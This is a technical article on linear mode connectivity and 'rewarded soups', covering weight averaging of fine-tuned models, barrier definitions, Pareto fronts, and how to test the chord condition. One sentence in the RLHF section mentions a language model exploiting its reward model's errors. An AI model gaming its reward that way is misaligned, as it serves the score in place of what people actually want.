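# Linear mode connectivity between models fine-tuned on different rewards

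## Weights, rewards and straight lines between networks

Linear mode connectivity (LMC) holds between two neural networks when performance does not drop along the straight line between their weights. Researchers first defined it for a single measure of performance, such as error on a test set. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) extended it to networks fine-tuned from one pre-trained model on different rewards, that is, different numerical scores for the same kind of output. Where LMC holds, someone who has one model that writes complete summaries and another that writes faithful ones can produce a range of compromises by averaging the models' weights in different proportions, with no further training.

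### Averaging the weights of a network

A neural network is a function f(x, θ), where x is an input such as an image or text, and θ is the list of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. LLaMA-7b, a language model that Rame and colleagues used, has about seven billion weights. Training changes θ in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. Each possible θ is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss is the height at that point. A "mode" is a low place where training settles.

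Large models are usually trained in stages. Pre-training is the long first stage on broad data, for instance predicting the next word of web text. Fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose, starting from the pre-trained weights θ_0 instead of random ones. Fine-tuning the same θ_0 in different ways gives endpoint models θ_1, θ_2 and so on with a shared initialisation.

Two endpoint models with the same architecture have weight lists of the same length, so one can average them entry by entry:

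θ_λ = (1 − λ) θ_1 + λ θ_2, with λ between 0 and 1.

As λ goes from 0 to 1, θ_λ moves along the straight line from θ_1 to θ_2. Every point on the line is a complete network, the same size and speed as the endpoints. An ensemble, by contrast, runs both networks and averages their outputs, which takes twice the compute.

There is no general reason to expect θ_λ to perform well. For example, the two-weight network f(x) = b · max(0, a · x) computes the same function with a = 1 and b = 4 as it does with a = 4 and b = 1. Both versions turn an input of 1 into 4. Averaging their weights gives a = b = 2.5, which turns 1 into 6.25 and gives the wrong output for every positive input. A real network chains such products through dozens of layers, so the errors can compound. The loss landscape is also not convex. It has many separate basins, and the loss may rise along a straight line from one to another.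 *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), which made weight averaging popular for fine-tuned models, called the method's success "perhaps surprising" for this reason.

### The error barrier

Whether a particular pair can be averaged is an empirical matter, and Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the standard way to measure it. Call the two trained networks W_1 and W_2, and let E(W) be the error of a network with weights W. Compute the error of αW_1 + (1 − α)W_2 for values of α from 0 to 1, take the highest error found, and subtract the mean of the two endpoint errors:

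barrier = max over α of E(αW_1 + (1 − α)W_2) − ½[E(W_1) + E(W_2)].

The pair is linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 evenly spaced values of α and accepted any barrier under 2%, to allow for noise. The table below applies the definition to three invented pairs and gives the percentage error at five points along the path.

| Pair | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | α = 1 | Endpoint mean | Barrier |
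|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 10.0 | 34.0 | 71.0 | 38.0 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 60.9 |
| C | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Pair A is connected and pair B clearly is not. Pair C fails the test with a barrier of 4 points, even though its error rises steadily from the better network to the worse one, with no bump. This happens because the barrier is measured from the mean of the two endpoint errors. The mean was a reasonable reference for Frankle and colleagues because they compared copies of one network that differed only in the random order and alteration of their training data, so both endpoints had nearly the same error. In *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis on combining networks, Crisostomi (2026) makes it part of the definition that the two endpoint losses must be roughly equal.

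*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) instead subtracts the larger of the two endpoint losses as the reference value. By that rule pair C has a barrier of zero, but so would a pair whose error jumped from 6% to 13.9% one step away from the better network. A stricter comparison uses the chord, the straight line between the endpoints' scores. At α = 0.25 the chord for pair C is 8.0, equal to the measured error. The choice of reference hardly matters when the endpoints are equally good, but it matters a great deal for models trained on different rewards, since each endpoint should beat the other on its own reward. The condition that Rame and colleagues state for several rewards therefore uses the chord.

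### Rewards and reinforcement learning from human feedback

A reward is a number that scores an output, and higher is better, so the problem to look for on the line between two networks is now a dip in reward rather than a bump in loss. R(θ) is the average reward of the outputs that a network with weights θ produces on a set of inputs. Some rewards are simple formulas, such as the number of words a generated image caption shares with captions that people wrote. For qualities that can't be written as a formula, researchers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict human judgement.

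In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. They trained a network r(x, y) that takes a post x and a summary y and returns a single number. They trained it so that the difference between two summaries' scores estimates the log odds that a person prefers the first to the second. A difference of 0 corresponds to an even chance, and a difference of 1 to a probability of about 73% that a person prefers the higher-scoring summary.

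Once the researchers have a reward model, they can use it to improve the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring summaries more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimise the instruction-following model against the reward model.

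The reward model is only an approximation of what people want. If training maximises its score and nothing else, the language model may end up exploiting its errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Stiennon and colleagues maximised

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

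where π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to summary y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the model had given it before reinforcement learning began. Averaged over the summaries that the current model writes, the logarithm is the KL divergence. Suppose β is 0.05, the setting that Rame and colleagues used for summaries. A summary that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start then loses 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12, from its reward.

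Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. A larger β holds the model nearer to its starting point, but the penalty compares output probabilities, so it restrains the weights only indirectly.

A single task can have more than one reward. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate summaries separately for coverage (how much of the important information is there) and accuracy (whether the post supports what the summary states), among other qualities. A grading prompt in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) makes the same distinction. Under that prompt, a summary fails on coverage if its reader would miss several important facts, and on accuracy if it adds things or mixes people up. Both can improve together when the starting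 model is poor. In a summary of fixed length, they also trade off, because every added detail is another chance to get something wrong.

Rame and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-7b on a reward model for completeness and another on a reward model for faithfulness. Given a news story from Malawi, the completeness model wrote that mobs were killing people suspected of being vampires and that the UN and the US embassy had declared no-go zones, but it reached its length limit mid-sentence. The faithfulness model wrote a sentence that is hard to fault but not very informative: "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death."

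### Pareto fronts and scalarised training

When rewards conflict, "better" needs a definition. One model Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the attainable models that no other attainable model dominates; on the front, raising one reward means lowering another. Consider four invented models:

| Model | Completeness | Faithfulness | Weighted sum, μ = (0.8, 0.2) | μ = (0.5, 0.5) | μ = (0.2, 0.8) |
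|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.78** | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.70 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.60 | **0.78** |

B beats C on both rewards, so nobody who cares about these two qualities has a reason to choose C. No model dominates A, B or D, so these three form the front, and the best choice among them depends on the user's priorities. The last three columns show the sum of the rewards weighted by a user's preferences μ, which are non-negative numbers that sum to 1. A is best for users who put more than two thirds of the weight on completeness, D is best for those who put more than two thirds on faithfulness, and B is best for everyone in between.

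In scalarised training, the developer picks a μ, fine-tunes a model to maximise the weighted sum Σ μ_i R_i, and repeats the process for other choices of μ. This is the standard baseline in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), and Rame and colleagues call the baseline itself MORL. The aim is a Pareto coverage set, which has at least one model for every point of the front. Maximising weighted sums can miss some of these points, even with perfect training. If B scored 0.55 on both rewards, none of the other three models would dominate it, but no μ would favour it, because its weighted sum would always be 0.55 and the better of A and D always reaches at least 0.60.

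The more practical problem is that each μ needs its own training run and its own stored model. The grid of μ values also has to be fine, because a small change in preferences can shift the best solution a long way. In steps of 0.1, two rewards give 11 combinations of preference weights, three give 66 and five give 1,001. The developer has to choose the grid before knowing who will use the models, and a user whose priorities fall between two grid points must use the nearest model or have another one trained.

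### One run per reward

The alternative that Rame and colleagues propose, which needs less computation, grew out of work with a single objective. People who fine-tune a model normally try many settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, then keep the best result and discard the rest. Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged the weights from these runs and called the result a model soup. Of their 72 fine-tuned versions of one image classifier, the best reached 80.38% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A plain average of all 72 reached 79.97%. A "greedy" soup, which takes the models in order of accuracy and keeps each one only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall, reached 81.03%. With a much larger network, the greedy soup reached 90.94%, a record at the time. Averaging can therefore produce a more accurate model than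 any of those averaged, but including some models lowers the accuracy. The practice has since spread to language models. Lambert mentions recipes in which developers train specialised models and merge their weights, and gives Cohere's Command A as an example.

All the ingredients of a model soup pursue the same goal and differ in their training settings. Rame and colleagues turned this round, keeping the settings fixed and changing the reward. Their recipe for a rewarded soup has three steps:

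1. From one shared initialisation, fine-tune N models θ_1 to θ_N, one for each reward R_1 to R_N.
2. Form averages Σ λ_i θ_i for many choices of the interpolation coefficients λ, which are non-negative and sum to 1. Score each average on a few validation examples by whatever the user cares about, and pick the best.
3. Use that single averaged network from then on.

Five rewards now need five training runs instead of the 1,001 the grid needed. Trying another λ takes some evaluation but no training, so λ can be chosen after the user's preferences are known. The preference weights μ describe how much a user values each reward, while the coefficients λ set how much of each endpoint's weights goes into the mixture. Setting λ equal to μ is a natural first guess, but the definitions don't guarantee that it is the best choice.

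For the Malawi story, the summary at λ = 0.4, where the completeness model contributes 60% of the weights, is a finished sentence reporting nine people killed and the declaration of no-go zones. At λ = 0.8 the summary omits the no-go zones and mentions only arrests, deaths and violence. Neither endpoint's summary gives the figure of nine deaths, so averaging the weights does more than combine the two endpoints' texts. The intermediate networks received no training of their own. If the rewards collapsed halfway along the line, as accuracy does for pair B, the averages would be worthless and the user would have only the endpoint models.

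## The condition for several rewards and what it does not imply

Rame and colleagues rule out such a collapse by assumption. Their Working Hypothesis 1 (Hypothesis 1 from here on) concerns N endpoint models θ_1 to θ_N with a shared initialisation, one for each of the rewards R_1 to R_N. It holds if, for every choice of interpolation coefficients λ and every reward k,

R_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i).

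The left side of the condition is reward k measured on the single network obtained by averaging the endpoint models' weights in the proportions λ. The right side, the chord, is the average of the endpoint models' separate scores on reward k, in the same proportions. Here i indexes models and k indexes rewards, so a tester has to measure each reward on every endpoint model, including those fine-tuned on a different reward.

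The inequality holds trivially when one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0, because both sides are then the score of the same endpoint model, so it is a real constraint only when at least two coefficients are nonzero. It must also hold for each reward separately, so a surplus on one reward can't make up for a shortfall on another. The table below gives invented scores for two endpoint models, where λ is the share of θ_2 in the average.

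| | λ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, measured | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Completeness, chord | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Gap | 0 | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.07 | 0 |
| Faithfulness, measured | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness, chord | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Gap | 0 | **−0.02** | +0.02 | +0.04 | 0 |

Completeness meets the condition at every point, but faithfulness fails it at λ = 0.25, so the pair as a whole fails. Faithfulness fails there even though its scores rise all the way from the worse endpoint to the better one and the midpoint is above the chord.

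A function is concave if its graph never falls below a chord between any two of its points. A reward that is concave over the region between the endpoint models meets the condition. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) assumes concavity to justify averaging two motion-generation models, one fine-tuned for adversarial scenarios and one for realistic ones. Hypothesis 1 is weaker than concavity because it uses only the chord between the endpoints. For example, a reward that runs 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1 along the five points of the table passes but isn't concave, because it climbs quickly, then slowly, then quickly again. Rame and colleagues prove approximate versions of their hypotheses for quadratic rewards, but in general they treat them as empirical questions.

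### Why the comparison uses the chord

The barrier that Frankle and colleagues defined can't replace this condition because it compares error along the path with the mean of the two endpoint errors, as pair C illustrated in the previous section. Even when error changes linearly along the path, the barrier is half the difference between the endpoint errors, or 10 points for errors of 10% and 30%. Models trained on different rewards are supposed to differ, and this spurious barrier grows as they specialise.

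Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, removed the problem by subtracting the chord at each point, where L is the loss or error:

barrier = max over α of {L(αθ_1 + (1 − α)θ_2) − [αL(θ_1) + (1 − α)L(θ_2)]}.

They preferred this version because it gives a barrier of zero to a loss that changes linearly. Usage has not settled, though. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, subtract the chord, while *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which averages an instruction-following language model with a reasoning one, uses the worse endpoint as its reference, as Song and Zheng do. The choice changes the verdict on two invented paths with the same endpoints:

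| Error (%) | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | α = 1 | Barrier from mean | From worse endpoint | From chord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Early jump | 10 | 28 | 29 | 29.5 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 13 |

Only the chord distinguishes the two paths. On the second path, mixing in a quarter of the weaker model loses nearly all the advantage of the stronger one, and this loss does not show up against either of the other references. Hypothesis 1 amounts to a chord barrier of zero on every reward, with the sign reversed for rewards.

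Endpoints this unequal do occur. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) describes interpolation between language models that had learned to reason by different training methods. On one path, the loss on correct answers to school mathematics problems fell steadily from 4.93 to 2.25. The endpoint mean is 3.59, so Frankle's barrier would be at least 1.34 even though the loss never rises. The paper treats the two models as members of one basin, which is reasonable if the question is whether performance breaks down between them. Only the intermediate values would show whether the loss also stays on or below the chord, since the early jump in the table is steady too.

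### Two meanings of "interpolated rewards"

Rame and colleagues require that the rewards of the interpolated weights exceed "the interpolated rewards". They also contrast their method, rewarded soup (RS), with scalarised training (MORL) by writing that "MORL interpolates the rewards, RS interpolates the weights". Interpolating rewards means different things in these two statements. In the condition, the interpolated rewards are the chord, an average of scores that finished models have already received, whereas in scalarised training they are an average of the reward functions themselves, which a new model is then trained to maximise.

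Anyone with the endpoint models can reach the chord without averaging weights, by choosing randomly between the models for each prompt. If the completeness model gets each prompt with probability 0.6 and the faithfulness model gets it with probability 0.4, the expected score on each reward exactly equals the chord's value at λ = 0.4. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes this kind of random mixture as a standard way to fill in a Pareto front from a few policies (rules for choosing outputs, here language models). A weight average that only just satisfies Hypothesis 1 is therefore no better, on average scores, than choosing randomly between its endpoints.

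The interpolated network may still be preferable to random routing, because only one network has to stay in memory and the output for any single prompt can be a compromise. Random routing gives one reader a complete summary and the next a faithful one. The *Practical Guide* distinguishes users who care about the average over many runs from users who care about each outcome, and notes that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. The condition doesn't reflect this difference because it compares only average rewards.

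Scalarised training sets a higher standard. For any preference weights μ and any interpolation coefficients λ,

max over θ of Σ_k μ_k R_k(θ) ≥ max over i of Σ_k μ_k R_k(θ_i) ≥ Σ_i λ_i Σ_k μ_k R_k(θ_i).

The first inequality holds because the endpoint models are among the networks that scalarised training could return. The second holds because a mean can't exceed the largest number in it. The expression on the right is the chord's value to a user with preferences μ, so a perfect scalarised run is never worse than the chord for that user, and it may be much better. Suppose two endpoint models score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two rewards, so the chord's midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). If the averaged network scores (0.6, 0.6), it is above the chord. But if training on the sum of the two rewards would have produced (0.8, 0.8), the average achieves only a third of the possible improvement over the midpoint.

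A plausible reason for such a difference is that a scalarised run receives both rewards while it trains and can search for outputs that do well on both. In a rewarded soup, each run receives only one reward, and nothing in training pushes the endpoint models towards weights that combine well. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) argues that each expert is well optimised for its own objective, but that the merged model can do badly on all of them if the experts vary a great deal. Real scalarised runs are also imperfect, so the inequality bounds what such training could achieve and doesn't predict the result of a particular run.

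### Hypothesis 2 and Lemma 1

Rame and colleagues need another assumption to claim that a soup offers the best available compromises. Their Working Hypothesis 2 is that the set of all averages Σ λ_i θ_i is a Pareto coverage set for the rewards R_1 to R_N. This means that for every combination of scores on the Pareto front, some λ gives a network with those scores.

Definitions of a coverage set differ slightly in strictness. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) requires the scores of the set to equal the Pareto front, so every average in a soup would have to be Pareto-optimal. A looser definition allows a soup to contain averages that are not Pareto-optimal, as long as it also contains a network for each point of the front. The looser definition is enough for the result below.

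The front also depends on which networks count as attainable. A better pre-trained model, more data or a different learning algorithm could raise all the scores. Rame and colleagues accept that the true front is unknown in real applications, so they define it relative to the weights that fine-tuning can reach within a shared procedure. In practice, they compare the soup with scalarised runs that use the same initialisation and settings. Matching those runs is evidence for Hypothesis 2, but it can't show that no better network exists.

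The payoff is their Lemma 1. Suppose that Hypothesis 2 holds and that a user's own reward is linear in the training rewards, R̂ = Σ μ_i R_i, with preference weights μ. Then some λ gives an averaged network that is optimal for R̂. The proof is short:

1. Let θ be an attainable network that maximises R̂, and suppose that θ is not on the Pareto front.
2. Some other attainable network θ′ then scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Its weighted sum is larger than that of θ, which contradicts the choice of θ. So θ is on the front.
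3. By Hypothesis 2, the soup contains a network with the same score as θ on every reward. That network has the same R̂ and is also optimal.

The second step can fail when a preference weight is zero. For a user who cares only about completeness, μ = (1, 0), two networks that score (0.9, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.5) can both maximise the user's reward, yet the second dominates the first. The second network improves only on the reward with zero weight, so the weighted sum doesn't increase and there is no contradiction. The corresponding guarantee in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) requires all coefficients to be strictly positive.

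The proof can be repaired by choosing, from the networks that maximise R̂, one with the highest total on the zero-weight rewards. Any network that dominated the chosen one would have to match it on R̂ and beat it on that total, which is impossible. The chosen network is therefore on the front, and the third step works as before. The lemma still holds if the maxima exist, but when a user gives some rewards zero weight, not every network that is optimal for that user lies on the front.

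The argument also covers some non-linear user rewards. Rame and colleagues list the restriction to linear user rewards as a limitation of their theory, but the proof uses linearity only to conclude that a dominating network has a higher R̂. This conclusion holds for any user reward that increases whenever a training reward increases. The *Practical Guide* defines the Pareto front in terms of all such increasing functions, including non-linear ones. The lemma can't cover a user who cares about something that the training rewards don't measure, or who wants less of one of them beyond a certain point. For example, if a training reward rises with length, the lemma can't cover someone who likes detailed summaries up to 100 words and dislikes longer ones.

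The lemma also gives no recipe for finding λ. It guarantees only that a suitable mixture exists.

### Neither hypothesis implies the other

In the example with endpoints at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the soup satisfies Hypothesis 1 but violates Hypothesis 2. The midpoint scores (0.6, 0.6), which is above the chord, but a network elsewhere in weight space scores (0.8, 0.8) and dominates it. Hypothesis 1 compares the line only with its own endpoints, so it can hold even when better weights exist off the line.

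The condition doesn't guarantee that an average is worth using. Suppose θ_1 scores (0.9, 0.8) on two rewards and θ_2 scores (0.5, 0.6). An average that scores (0.75, 0.72) meets the condition because it is above the chord's midpoint, (0.7, 0.7), on both rewards. But θ_1 scores higher than the average on both, so there is no reason to choose the average. This can happen when training on one reward also improves the other.

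In an example of the opposite case, the endpoints are still at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the averages between them score (0.67, 0.17), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.17, 0.67). All three are below the chord, so Hypothesis 1 fails badly. Yet moving along the line always raises one reward and lowers the other, so no average dominates another. If fine-tuning can't reach anything better, these poor compromises are the best available, so every network on the line is Pareto-optimal and the soup satisfies Hypothesis 2.

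The point (0.4, 0.4) is optimal only if random routing is not allowed. A coin flip between the endpoint models has expected scores of (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both rewards. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) gives a similar example with five possible actions. All five look Pareto-optimal when compared one by one, but random mixtures of the others dominate two of them. The same applies to the invented models in the previous section. Scalarised training could not find the model at (0.55, 0.55), between those at (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), but a coin flip between those two reaches (0.6, 0.6). Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that maximising weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy when randomised policies are available, but may miss some when they are not.

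Rame and colleagues define the front over attainable weights, which need not include a network that behaves like a random mixture of two others. Even if random mixtures are allowed, a soup can fail Hypothesis 1 without containing a bad compromise. The pair in the first table fails at λ = 0.25, where the averaged network scores 0.76 for completeness and 0.38 for faithfulness, a total of 1.14. Every random mixture of the two endpoint models has a total of 1.10, so none can match the averaged network on both rewards.

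Hypothesis 1 therefore sets a lower bound, which can be calculated directly from the endpoint models. Confirming it still leaves Hypothesis 2, which is harder to confirm because it concerns the maximum, and the reference value for that depends on networks nobody has trained.

### The verdict depends on the scale

Rewards often have arbitrary units, but the choice of units does not affect whether the condition holds. Replacing a reward R with aR + b, where a is positive, multiplies both sides of the condition by a and, because the interpolation coefficients sum to 1, adds b to both. The condition is therefore unaffected when Rame and colleagues rescale some of their captioning rewards so that the initial model scores 1 and the worst model scores 0.

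Other increasing transformations can change whether the condition holds. If the endpoint models score 0 and 1 and the averaged model scores 0.6, the condition holds because the chord is at 0.5. Squaring all the scores leaves the endpoints at 0 and 1 but lowers the averaged model to 0.36, so the condition fails, even though the networks and their ranking are the same. Taking square roots can have the opposite effect. An averaged model that scores 0.3 fails the condition, but the square root of its score is about 0.55, which passes. Concave increasing transformations, such as the square root, never turn a pass into a failure, and convex ones, such as the square, never turn a failure into a pass.

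The choice of scale is a practical one for reward models that learn from human comparisons, because a difference between two of their scores is an estimate of log odds. A researcher could report the raw score or convert it into the probability that a person prefers the output to some fixed reference text. Suppose for simplicity that all of a model's outputs get the same score, measured relative to that reference:

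| Scores of θ_1, average, θ_2 | Raw score against chord | As win probabilities | Probability against chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1.9, 4 | 1.9 < 2.0, fails | 0.50, 0.87, 0.98 | 0.87 > 0.74, passes |
| −4, −1.9, 0 | −1.9 > −2.0, passes | 0.02, 0.13, 0.50 | 0.13 < 0.26, fails |

Both scales are valid, so a finding that a soup lies above the chord is incomplete without the unit. The unit also matters in supervised learning. Sharma and colleagues measure barriers both in cross-entropy loss, which depends on how confident the network is, and in the share of wrong answers. The same pair of networks can give different results on the two measures.

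Pareto dominance depends only on which of two models scores higher on each reward, so strictly increasing transformations of the models' average scores do not affect it or whether Hypothesis 2 holds. Transforming the scores of individual outputs before averaging, however, can reverse which model scores higher. For example, if one model's outputs score 0 and 1 on two prompts and another's score 0.6 on both, the second model has the higher mean, but squaring each score before averaging changes the means to 0.5 and 0.36. Changing the reward for individual outputs therefore changes the objective, and neither hypothesis will necessarily still hold.

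### From pairs to three or more models

With three endpoint models, the possible averages fill a triangle. Testing each pair covers only the edges, where one coefficient is zero. Hypothesis 1 also includes the interior, because it applies to every λ.

The edges can be perfect while the centre fails. Suppose that all three endpoint models score 1 on some reward and that their averages score

R = 1 − 21.6 λ_1 λ_2 λ_3.

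On every edge the product is zero and the reward stays at 1, so each pair is linearly mode connected. At the equal average, where each coefficient is 1/3, the product is 1/27 and the reward falls to 0.2. The formula is artificial, but the definition for pairs allows it.

Some definitions include the stronger requirement. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) define a basin as a convex region of weight space (containing the whole line between any two of its points) in which the loss at most points is close to the region's average. Three networks in such a region can't have a large patch of bad averages between them. Research on networks trained from scratch has also had to distinguish pairs from larger groups, because researchers first reorder one network's neurons to match another's. Sharma and colleagues point out that merging three or more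 such networks requires a single reordering of each one that suits all the others, and that most of the earlier evidence concerned pairs. *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries* likewise notes that the best-known demonstration covered two models and had little on larger groups. Fine-tuned models that share an initialisation don't need reordering, but even when every pair averages well, the average of all the models still has to be checked.

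### How to test the condition

The condition covers infinitely many mixtures, so an experiment can refute it or support it but can't fully verify it. The quantity to estimate is the gap to the chord for each reward,

g_k(λ) = R_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) − Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i),

and the condition holds if no gap is negative.

A test starts with a grid of λ values. Entezari and colleagues evaluated only the midpoint, after finding that the barrier there differed from the maximum by less than 0.0001. But they compared networks trained on the same task, and the paths between such networks tend to be symmetric. Testing only the midpoint is unsafe when the rewards differ, and would have missed the failure at λ = 0.25 in the first table. Rame and colleagues use 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

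Even when the endpoints are equally good, a path can be above the chord in one place and below it in another. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) interpolated between 50 pairs of image classifiers at 25 evenly spaced values of λ. The networks had trained from different random starting points, and the researchers had reordered the neurons of one network in each pair to match the other. Accuracy rose slightly near each endpoint and then dropped towards the middle. For their 16-times-widened network, the average gain at λ = 0.1 was 0.18 percentage points. A coarse grid of λ values may therefore catch only the rise or only the drop.

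Each averaged network needs a score on all N rewards. With weights in steps of 0.1, two rewards require 11 networks and 22 scores, but five require 1,001 networks and 5,005 scores, so testers will usually have to sample. A sensible sample includes the equal average, some points on the edges, and random mixtures.

The models must not have trained on the prompts, and the prompts used to choose λ should be separate from those used to measure the gap. Kiss and colleagues' results show why the separation matters. For pairs of the same wide networks without any reordering, a λ fixed in advance gave an average accuracy 0.073 points below the nearer endpoint. When the researchers picked the best λ on the test images, the loss became a gain of 0.056 points. This search can never show a loss because it includes the endpoint itself, and the researchers warn that the method contaminates the data.

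The gap also needs an error bar, which is wider than that of a single score because the endpoint scores are estimates too. For the gap at the midpoint, if all three scores have independent errors of the same size σ, the error is σ√(1 + ¼ + ¼), or about 1.22σ. Running every network on the same prompts reduces the error, since a difficult prompt tends to lower all the scores together. The tester can then compute the gap for each prompt and estimate the standard error from the spread of those values. With 500 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.6 in the gap per prompt, the standard error is about 0.027. A measured gap of +0.03 then has a 95% interval from roughly −0.02 to +0.08, so its sign remains uncertain. With 5,000 prompts, the interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.05.

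Testing two rewards at nine interior points takes 18 comparisons, so a few small negative gaps will often appear by chance even if the true scores lie exactly on the chord. The tester should therefore fix a tolerance beforehand, in the units of each reward. According to Sharma and colleagues, researchers typically set the threshold at the expected sampling noise of the loss estimate. That is easier to defend for rewards than Frankle and colleagues' 2%, because a reward model's score has no natural percentage scale.

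Using more prompts reduces the uncertainty about one set of endpoint models, but it doesn't show whether another set, trained the same way with different random seeds, would behave alike. Frankle and colleagues averaged over nine combinations of starting points and training runs, and Entezari and colleagues averaged over five pairs. In Kiss and colleagues' experiment, the gain of 0.18 points had a standard deviation of 0.14 across pairs, so a single pair could easily have shown no gain, or twice as much. For fine-tuned models, the starting point stays the same and the seeds vary the order of the prompts and the sampled outputs. For each reward, the most useful figure is the smallest gap found, with its λ and its variation across seeds, because an average over λ would hide a failure as narrow as the one in the first table.

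## Why the condition holds when fine-tuned weights stay close

Measuring the gap to the chord shows whether one soup meets the condition, but gives no reason to expect that other soups will. The simplest reason would be that reward k is concave in the model weights over the whole region that the endpoint models span. By Jensen's inequality, a concave function's value at a weighted average of points is at least the same weighted average of its values at those points. Applied to the endpoint models with any λ, this is Hypothesis 1 for reward k. The argument doesn't require the endpoint models to be well trained or θ_k to be the best model for reward k.

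Concavity is sufficient but not necessary, since a reward can rise unevenly and still stay above the chord. The condition fails if the reward dips below the chord somewhere between the endpoints. This happens in the two-weight network f(x) = b · max(0, a · x) from the first section if the correct output for x = 1 is 4 and the reward is −(ab − 4)². The weights (1, 4) and (4, 1) both earn the maximum reward of 0, but halfway between them the output is 6.25 and the reward is about −5.1. This reward is concave in the network's output but not in its weights, because the network multiplies one weight by the other.

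### How distance limits a dip

Even without concavity, a smooth reward can't dip far between two points that are close together. A function is L-smooth if its slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. For an L-smooth loss, Song and Zheng give a standard result: the loss at the midpoint exceeds the mean of the endpoint losses by at most (L/8)‖θ_1 − θ_2‖², where ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights. Rewards obey the same inequality with the sign reversed. At a point θ_λ on the line between the models, it becomes

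R_k(θ_λ) ≥ (1 − λ) R_k(θ_1) + λ R_k(θ_2) − (L/2) λ(1 − λ) ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖².

Halving the distance between the endpoint models therefore cuts the largest possible shortfall to a quarter. Song and Zheng assume that both models have reached points where the slope of the loss is roughly zero. The inequality holds without this assumption, which matters because there is no reason to expect a model trained on R_2 to be at a flat point of R_1. However, the bound depends on L, the largest curvature in any direction. In a network with billions of weights, L may be so large that the bound permits almost any shortfall.

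A reward lies below the chord if it curves upwards along the line, and above it if it curves downwards. If the reward's second derivative with respect to λ is a constant c, the reward minus the chord is exactly −cλ(1 − λ)/2, which is positive when c is negative.

### Quadratic rewards with equal curvature in all directions

Rame and colleagues analyze the case where every reward is a concave quadratic, which approximates any smooth reward near its maximum. Jensen's inequality already gives Hypothesis 1 in this case, so their lemmas address the harder question behind Hypothesis 2, which is how close the soup comes to the best attainable weights.

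Their Lemma 2 assumes that each reward has the form

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i ‖θ − θ_i‖².

The positive number η_i is the curvature of reward i and is the same in every direction. The endpoint model θ_i is also the global maximum of R_i, so training has fully succeeded. A user with preference weights μ wants the θ that maximises Σ μ_i R_i. At that point the slope is zero, so Σ μ_i η_i (θ − θ_i) = 0, and solving for θ gives

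θ = Σ μ_i η_i θ_i / Σ μ_i η_i.

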